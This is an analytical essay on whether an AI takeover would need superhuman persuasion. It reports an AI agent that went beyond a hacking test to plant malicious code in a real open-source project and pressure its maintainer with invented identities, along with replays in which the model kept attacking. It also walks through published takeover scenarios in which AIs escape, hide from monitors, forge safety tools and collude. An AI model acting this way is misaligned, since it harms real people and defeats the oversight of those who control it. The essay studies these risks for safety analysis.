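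Hoxhunt, a company that sells anti-phishing training, has repeatedly compared AI with its own experts at phishing. It reported that AI was 31% less effective than the experts in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. The company profits from alarm about AI, but the direction of the trend is plausible, since models improved greatly in those two years.

A longer deception is closer to what a takeover scenario would involve. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues had 22 people chat for a week with both a human and an AI, without telling them which was which. Each partner tried to build trust and then asked for a small favour. The AI got 46% of participants (ten people) to comply, and the human operators got 18% (four people). With so few participants, luck may explain part of the gap, and the favour was harmless. Still, the result suggests that AI can keep up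 a false friendship for a week without special help.

### An AI agent and a software maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to manipulate a real gatekeeper without anyone telling it to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could hack by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted on the live internet, in some cases against real people. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs.

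The most serious case involved myNetwork, a free program for scanning networks. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent had wrongly concluded that infecting this program would get it into the test network. It submitted an update containing hidden malicious code, then used false identities to press the maintainer, who decides which changes go into the program, to accept it.

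Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas looking for software projects to improve his CV, noticed the code and posted a warning. The agent insisted that the update was harmless and used a second account, under a German engineer's name, to agree with itself. Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies made him "second-guess" whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the update. The agent had also emailed the maintainer and another developer, without success.

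AISI had made this behaviour easier in several ways. To find out the most the models could do, it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible to the agent by permitted means, though agents sometimes broke the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve it.

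AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". Attentive people stopped the agent, and no technical barrier would have reliably done so.

Experts disagree about what the incident shows about AI. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that people asked a system to hack and it hacked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried, because agents from several developers have used methods that nobody authorised. Their dispute is about why the agent lied, which does not change the lies the maintainer faced.

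### One refusal

Mythos 5, a leading model, invented several people and lied freely but still failed to persuade the maintainer of a small software project. This is good evidence that it does not have near-irresistible powers of persuasion, at least in writing and when it is trying to finish a hacking task.

But this case is very weak evidence about how often such attempts would fail. An agent that succeeded nine times out of ten would still sometimes be refused, and we have only one serious attempt. Demir's warning also came before the maintainer's decision, and we don't know what the maintainer would have done without it. Demir found the malicious code because he happened to be looking for something to put on his CV that week.

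Demir also had an unusually good way to settle the argument, because he could run the code and see what it did. An administrator deciding whether an agent needs wider access may have no comparable test.

Human attackers have succeeded against a similar gatekeeper by being more patient. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years making useful contributions to the project, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that the overworked maintainer was too slow. The maintainer eventually gave Jia Tan partial control of the project. Freund found the back door largely because he noticed that logging in took half a second longer than it should.

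The XZ attack required only ordinary persuasion, and most of it consisted of doing good work. An AI agent could do that kind of work on hundreds of projects at once. The agents in AISI's test used a much cruder approach, but one left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

### Whether a model would stop itself

Better information might have stopped the agent if it had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI's October follow-up by replaying the incident in a simulation. They edited the summary the model used as its memory to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

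Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. It did so even with all 16 edits, when it usually answered, if asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Its reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files.

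Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues tested in this way often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the conversation from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

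This means gatekeepers can't count on an AI to hold back once it has evidence that it is deceiving a real person. It doesn't measure how well people resist manipulation, because a simulator stood in for the outside world.

### People who help a chatbot of their own accord

An AI may also get help from people it never tried to recruit. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o was known for its warm and often flattering replies, and some users described losing it as losing a friend or partner. They campaigned to get it back, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

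There is no sign that GPT-4o planned any of this, but its users got OpenAI to reverse a decision to withdraw it, which is a kind of help that a misaligned AI might well want. The campaign failed in the end, though. Users were also asking for a product they liked, at no risk to themselves, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen. The campaign is better evidence that people will defend an AI they are fond of than that they would break rules for it.

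Some people have gone further after long conversations with a chatbot. The New York Times reported in August 2025 on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness who talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks. He came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. With ChatGPT's encouragement, he wrote to security agencies to warn them. The delusion ended after he asked Google's Gemini, a rival chatbot, which replied that his story was very unlikely to be true.

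The best figures on how common such cases are come from the companies. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. That would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million of its 800 million users. The estimates don't show how many people a chatbot made ill, because several people in every thousand have a psychotic disorder anyway, and many of them presumably use ChatGPT.

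In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude affected users' judgement in 1.5 million conversations. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in about one conversation in 1,300, and of distorting the user's actions in about one in 6,000. An AI classifier flagged these risks from the text, so the number of people who did something they would regret could be much lower. It could also be higher, since some people act without telling the chatbot.

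Even a tiny percentage of a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users is a lot of people, and an AI that wanted helpers could look for them among those already devoted to it. They would often be poor helpers, because people with delusions tend to attract attention and few of them control anything an AI would need. Brooks contacted the authorities, which a secretive AI would want to avoid, although they mostly ignored him. A stable, well-placed employee who was merely fond of their assistant would be a better recruit, but nobody has published figures on how much such people would do for it.

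### Second approvals, time and suspicion

Organisations can guard against employees being fooled by requiring a second person to approve risky requests. This helps most when each person is already fairly resistant. If a message fools 2% of people, it fools two people who judge it independently only 0.04% of the time, a fiftyfold improvement. If it fools 31% of people, it still fools both about 10% of the time, only about a threefold improvement.

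The second opinion also has to come from a source the deceiver doesn't control. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong got a message about a secret payment and was suspicious. The employee then joined a video call with fake versions of the firm's finance chief and several colleagues, and afterwards transferred about $25 million. Consulting other people made things worse because the fraudsters had faked everyone else on the call. Brooks and Demir did better because they took their doubts to an independent source.

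This is a problem for any company that lets one AI system write the request, summarise the evidence and advise the second approver, because both approvals would then depend on the same system's judgement. Using another AI as a check may not solve it, since a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can be misled by it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in an earlier incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

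Time helps fraud victims partly because banks can stop a payment after it is made. In 2024 the FBI's recovery team got banks to freeze about two thirds of the $848 million at stake in the cases it took on. A company can similarly withdraw an AI's access, but that may not help much if the AI has already copied itself elsewhere. For access requests, the delay has to come before the approval takes effect.

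Many people are also becoming wary of anything that comes from AI. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes how Scott Shambaugh, who maintains a popular plotting tool, rejected an AI agent's contribution because the project didn't accept any from agents. The agent then allegedly published a post accusing him of insecurity, and apologised the next day. A blanket rule like this is hard to argue with because it applies however good the contribution is.

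But the rule works only if people know they are dealing with an AI. Demir thought he was arguing with a human hacker, because he didn't expect an AI to be able to lie to real developers. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that another agent got several projects to accept its code without disclosing that it was an AI, and then cited this work when it emailed maintainers to offer paid consulting. It told one of them that it was an AI only after making contact. Suspicion of AI also helps little inside a company that has chosen to use an AI agent, because the staff are supposed to read the agent's messages and act on them.

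Estimates of how much these safeguards would reduce the risk from a capable misaligned AI are still largely guesswork. The eight researchers surveyed by Levy and colleagues for the research organisation FAR.AI disagreed widely about where AI persuasion is most dangerous.

The most dependable safeguards work even when nobody sees through a lie. After the July incident, AISI began restricting which parts of the internet an agent can reach during hacking tests, and building monitoring that can block an action while the test is still running. If the agent had been unable to reach GitHub, the site that hosts myNetwork, it could not have pressured the maintainer, however persuasive it was. Such limits are easy to justify in a test but harder to keep in ordinary business, where an agent that can't email a customer or change a program is much less useful.

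## Published takeover stories with the persuasion limited

Restricting what an AI agent can reach blocks one route to power, but the AIs in the best-known takeover stories have several. They combine persuasion with hacking, money and engineering, so we have to go through each story step by step to test whether it depends on superhuman persuasion. Three are detailed enough for that: a short one Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2008, a longer one in his 2025 book with Nate Soares, and *AI 2027*, by a group of forecasters.

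### Laboratory products ordered by email

Yudkowsky told the oldest of the three in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an Oxford University Press collection. An AI has suddenly become much cleverer than any human, and has an internet connection but no hands. It gets its own technology in four steps:

1. It learns to design proteins that do particular jobs in a complicated chemical process.
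2. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make the products and send them by courier. Some of these laboratories promised delivery within 72 hours.
3. It finds at least one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the contents of the vials as instructed.
4. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that takes instructions, and the AI uses it to build better machines.

Yudkowsky imagined that this might take a week. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in that time.

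The story involves people only at steps 2 and 3. The laboratory has to accept an order from a customer it has never met, and the helper has to follow a recipe. Of the three ways to get the helper, only fooling them counts as persuasion, and the cover story can be ordinary. Someone who thinks they are doing odd jobs for a small biotechnology company has no reason to resist. If they turn the work down, they probably won't report it, so the AI can ask someone else.

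Limiting the AI to better-than-expert persuasion therefore doesn't change the story, and limiting it to ordinary persuasion might delay the AI by a few days. The story becomes doubtful only if the AI can't mislead anyone at all, because a laboratory that knew who was placing the order and why would presumably refuse.

Screening is a more serious obstacle than the helper's common sense. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that governments could require DNA laboratories to check that they aren't making anything known to be dangerous. That would help against an AI that ordered a known virus, but much less against one that ordered an entirely new design, unless the laboratories also checked who their customers were.

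The story's main weakness is the engineering. AI can now predict how most proteins fold and can design new ones, so step 1 looks much less far-fetched than it did in 2008. But nobody has built anything like the machine in step 4, which the AI in the story gets right more or less on the first try.

Without that assumption, the AI needs far more from its helper, because a less brilliant design takes more laboratory work. Suppose each round of work carries a 5% chance that the helper becomes suspicious and tells somebody. If one round is enough, the AI stays hidden 95% of the time. If it takes 50 rounds of failed mixtures and new instructions, the chance falls to 0.95^50, or about 8%. A helper who spends months on such work would also want to know what it was for, and would need a better story than one who mixes a few vials in an afternoon.

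### Sable

In Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a company called Galvanic runs a new AI, Sable, on 200,000 chips overnight to work on mathematics. Sable realises that it could get more of what it wants if it were free. It solves some modest problems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the proof would attract too much attention.

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the plot in detail. The table lists how Sable gets past people at each stage.

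| Stage | How Sable gets past people | Persuasion it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The overnight test | It thinks in a way the safety monitors don't recognise, and plants thoughts that Galvanic's next round of training will strengthen | None, but it has to hide its aims |
| Release | Companies, and later the public, use it because it is useful | None |
| Escape | It steals a copy of itself, for example by hacking or by hiding the data in ordinary file transfers | None |
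| Computing power | It gets 2,000 chips through theft, bank fraud, blackmail or diverted servers | None or ordinary |
| Money and helpers | It befriends lonely people, runs scams, influences lobbyists, and takes remote jobs using fake video in the interviews | Ordinary, on a huge scale |
| Access to biology laboratories | It bribes researchers, funds dubious laboratories abroad, and promotes laboratory software and robots that an AI can run | Ordinary or none |
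| The virus | A researcher releases it by accident, believing that it will cure diseases | Ordinary |
| The aftermath | Patients need the cures Sable designs, and robots replace workers who have died | None |

Sable never persuades a determined person who knows what it is, and one detail suggests that it couldn't. It sabotages rival AI projects but can't reach some military laboratories because their computers are not connected to any outside network. An AI with near-irresistible persuasion could still have phoned someone who worked there or a member of their family.

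Capping Sable at better-than-expert persuasion therefore makes no important difference to the story. Sable's strength is its reach, since a smaller version, Sable-mini, is available to everyone, and Sable can keep a file on every person on Earth. In experiments with current models, information about the listener made arguments only slightly more persuasive, so the files would probably help Sable more in choosing whom to approach than in deciding what to say.

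Limiting Sable to ordinary persuasion would make its takeover slower and riskier. Suppose it needs 10,000 separate scams, friendships and false identities, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading an investigator back to it. Sable would stay hidden about 90% of the time. If it were less persuasive and needed ten times as many attempts, that would fall to about 37%. The true odds per attempt are unknown. They could be tiny, because the FBI already receives hundreds of thousands of fraud complaints a year, and a victim would report a scammer rather than an AI conspiracy. But if they were 1 in 1,000, Sable would almost certainly be exposed even with only 10,000 attempts.

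Delay would also hurt Sable. Within about five months of its escape, its main worry is that somebody else will build a competing AI. If recruitment took two years, Sable would have to sabotage many more rivals.

The story could drop most of the details that make the virus stage look the most fragile, including the gullible researcher, the distracted security monitor and the neighbours who play the bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult. Sable has other ways into a laboratory, and a bribed technician or a robot could replace the researcher. But Sable does need the virus, which has to spread around the world as a mild cold and then give people 12 kinds of cancer, while leaving Sable able to decide who gets cured. Sable also has to break into its own developer and swap the contents of a product about to go on sale, without anyone noticing. Both assumptions remain when strong persuasion is removed,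 and they are much bolder than anything in the table's last column.

AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes a video team made when it retold the story. In the video, Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, which is closer to how today's models work. The team concludes that a dangerous scenario may not need a new kind of AI. None of the listed changes concerns how persuasive Sable is. But an AI that reasons in words is easier to monitor, so this design may make it harder for Sable to hide.

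Yudkowsky and Soares don't base their argument on these details. They write in *Resources for Part II* that the story isn't a prediction, and in *Why did you pick this setup?* that Sable has many options, all leading to the same end. This is a reasonable reply to objections about the bagpipes but a weaker one to doubts about the hacking, because most of Sable's options begin with an undetected escape.

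Their other fallback removes the human helpers altogether. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that the published story is an especially slow and comprehensible version. Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped straight to superintelligence. This version would need almost no persuasion, but Sable would need a way to make itself smarter without changing its own goals, which it lacks for three years in the published story. A Lawfare review of the book lists whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity among the questions it leaves open. Judging by this story, the answer depends on how good AI could get at hacking and biology, and hardly at all on how persuasive it is.

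### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings, and in the worse one humans die out in 2030. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses an AI called Agent-4 to do its research. The AI never escapes, but Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's.

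Agent-4 would gain little by escaping. *AI 2027* explains in a note that humans might notice an escape, whereas an AI that stays put and seems trustworthy keeps getting more responsibility. The story's gatekeepers are therefore committees, officials and generals, rather than a guard deciding whether to let the AI out of a box.

| Date in the story | What people agree to | Why they agree |
|---|---|---|
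| October 2027 | A committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it is misaligned | The evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese rival is two months behind |
| November 2027 | The committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy | Agent-5 fakes reassuring safety evidence and promises profits and a lead over China |
| December 2027 | Politicians and officials rely on its advice every day | It is the best adviser they have ever had, and it quietly trades favours |
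| 2028 | The US military takes humans out of the loop | Agent-5 warns of terrifying Chinese weapons, while China's AIs give the same warning about America |
| 2028 | Workers build robot factories | The pay is excellent |
| 2029 | Both countries hand over to a joint AI, Consensus-1 | It looks like a peace treaty, but the AIs have made a deal with each other |
| 2030 | Governments let the robot economy expand onto land where people live, and Consensus-1 then kills them | There are trillions of dollars at stake; after that, Consensus-1 uses force |

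*AI 2027* deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything. It describes Agent-5 as much better at politics than the best human, but says the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good as "a typical corporate lobbyist". If that is right, the story passes the test at both levels.

They are clearly right about the most important decision in the table. Agent-4 doesn't argue its case before the October vote. Human researchers and executives do, and they mostly just need to point to China. The committee would have tied if one of the six in the majority had voted the other way, so a slightly more persuasive argument from the worried safety team might have mattered more than anything an AI said.

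The claim is harder to accept for November, when Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool gives the right answer in every test case but reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless, a deception no lobbyist could manage. If this counts as engineering rather than persuasion, the cap doesn't apply and the story survives. But if Agent-5 could deceive people only as well as a human fraudster can, OpenBrain's researchers might have a working tool, which would show them that Agent-5 was plotting against them. So the story probably requires Agent-5 to be superhuman at forgery, though not at charming people.

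In the published version, even suspicious people often soften after long conversations with Agent-5 because it is so lovable and wise. With ordinary persuasion, it would also win over fewer of these doubters, leaving more of them to write memos and talk to journalists. An employee had already leaked one such memo to the New York Times. AI 2027 says that humans could still have pulled the plug in December 2027, so a few more determined critics that autumn could have endangered Agent-5.

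Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, though, since it would lose almost nothing by starting to colonise space a few years late. Delay is therefore less of a problem for it than for Sable, particularly as the only AI close to catching up is also misaligned and prefers a deal.

In November 2025, the authors added a note to AI 2027 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo has also said that real events would probably be messier than the story. Neither qualification in itself makes the AI's persuasion more or less important. A later date would give people more time to build defences, but would also give officials more time to get used to taking an AI's advice.

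### Whether a loyal AI could protect people

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts most of that scenario's plot for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. He objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if one AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to put air filters and virus sensors in people's buildings.

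He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Together, these defences could cut it by a factor of 18. A disease that now passes from each patient to 15 others would then pass to fewer than one, and would die out. Even a chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already has a comfortable position to lose.

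But people have to want these defences, and Buterin recognises that an AI might convince enough of the public that nobody needs protection from it and that anyone who tries to arrange some is a criminal. He proposes a less uniform set of news sources and social networks, along with an AI that runs on a person's own device, is loyal to that person, and checks what other AIs tell them. This helper could be somewhat less intelligent than the persuader, because the person would no longer face the persuader alone. He admits that not everyone would have one in time, but thinks it would be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and key programmers.

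Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that nobody in this story ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. OpenBrain's only serious rival has raced just as hard and has its own misaligned AI, which American leaders wouldn't trust anyway. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked where the AI is that talks people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots, if defensive AI naturally keeps up with dangerous AI.

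A second chatbot, Gemini, ended Allan Brooks's delusion about encryption, which partly answers Yudkowsky's question. But Google hadn't built Gemini to do this, and Brooks only thought to ask it after three weeks.

Kokotajlo's reply is strong for anything that requires understanding Agent-5's research, but less convincing for ordinary political advice. His own story, AI 2027, contains a counterexample. It describes Agent-2, an older model, as mostly aligned, and OpenBrain still uses it as a monitor in late 2027. Agent-2 could not tell whether Agent-5's thought-reading tool was fake, but it could advise a senator not to hand over any power that the senator couldn't take back, since that advice doesn't require great intelligence. The experiment with AI wardens also found that an older, weaker model could more than halve a manipulator's success. Those manipulators were far from superintelligent,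 so the result may not carry over, but it suggests that an adviser can be useful without being as capable as the manipulator.

The harder problem is getting politicians to follow advice to be cautious. By then, those who refuse to use Agent-5 are losing to those who do, so following the advice would lose them elections. Buterin's plan works best if officials adopt their own checkers early, before they need to rely on the leading AI to keep their jobs.

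Commenters on Kokotajlo's post also discussed how people might catch an AI that was secretly holding back defences. Tom Davidson suggested asking the AI for its 50 best ideas and asking human experts for theirs. It would be suspicious if the experts found a great idea that the AI had missed. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could make a show of funding many defensive projects except the ones that would stop it, and that people would never agree on which omissions were damning. His objection seems right for a trusted AI. Davidson's check would be more useful a year earlier, when the AI is weaker and its owners have not yet made up their minds.

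Davidson also asked why misaligned AIs would make deals only with one another, when one of them could betray the rest to humans for a reward. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, doubted that people would credibly offer enough, and Thane Ruthenis argued that humans could not enforce a bargain with a superintelligence. If they are right, the treaty between the American and Chinese AIs is the most important act of persuasion in the story, and limiting how well AIs persuade humans would not affect it.

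### Types of scenario compared

None of the three stories needs near-irresistible persuasion. Only a story in which an AI escapes from a sealed computer through conversation alone depends on it, because the AI has no other abilities to use. Writers rarely limit an AI this way. Bostrom's list of AI superpowers, for example, also includes hacking and technology research.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could recruit a mass following more easily than a human cult leader could, because a god that answers prayers is easier to believe in. The AI may well attract converts this way, but keeping them would be harder, because the measured effects of a single conversation with an AI mostly fade within months. A large movement is also impossible to hide, so the AI would lose secrecy, which is the main advantage the AIs in the other stories have.

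The verdicts in the table cover only persuasion, and a scenario that works without strong persuasion can still be very unlikely. Suppose that in the email story the AI has a 90% chance of finding a helper and its molecular design has a 1% chance of working, for an overall chance of 0.9%. Replacing the helper with a perfectly obedient robot would raise that to only 1%, so the strongest objection to the story is about the chemistry. The last column gives the assumption each scenario depends on most once strong persuasion is ruled out.

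| Type of scenario | Persuasion it needs | What could replace persuasion | Verdict if persuasion is only ordinary | What it still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape by conversation alone | Near-irresistible, if it is to work reliably | Nothing, unless the AI can also hack or people use what it designs | Fails as a plan, though an occasional guard may give in | One guard can open the box and has to keep listening |
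| Mass recruitment, as in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* | Ordinary or better, kept up for years | Pay, or the authority of an existing leader | Much slower, easy to discover, and may fail | Followers stay loyal and leaders keep taking the AI's advice |
| Laboratory products by email | Ordinary | Pay, or robotic laboratories | Almost unchanged | Superhuman molecular engineering that works almost first time |
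| Hidden expansion, as with Sable | Ordinary, thousands of times over | Hacking, theft and pay | Slower, with more risk of discovery | Superhuman hacking and virus design |
| Trusted adviser, as in *AI 2027* | Ordinary, plus forged technical evidence | Usefulness, and fear of a rival country | Little changed, with somewhat more risk of discovery | Very fast AI research, and no trustworthy AI able to check the leading one |
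| A huge population of human-level AIs, as on Cold Takes | Ordinary | Rented or hacked servers, and pay | Slower, with more risk of discovery | The AIs can plot together without anyone noticing |
| Sudden breakdown of systems people rely on (Christiano) | None, but the AIs must hide their aims | Not needed | Unchanged | Many AIs seek influence and pass every test |
| Gradual disempowerment | None, though lobbying helps | Competition between companies and between countries | Almost unchanged | Progress continues and people fail to cooperate for many years |
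| A coup by people using AI | Ordinary, by the human plotters | AIs that do the work of soldiers and officials | Unchanged | Armed forces rely on AI, and the plotters control it |
| Deliberate mass killing by people using AI | None by the AI | Not needed | Unchanged | AI can make up for the killers' lack of skill |
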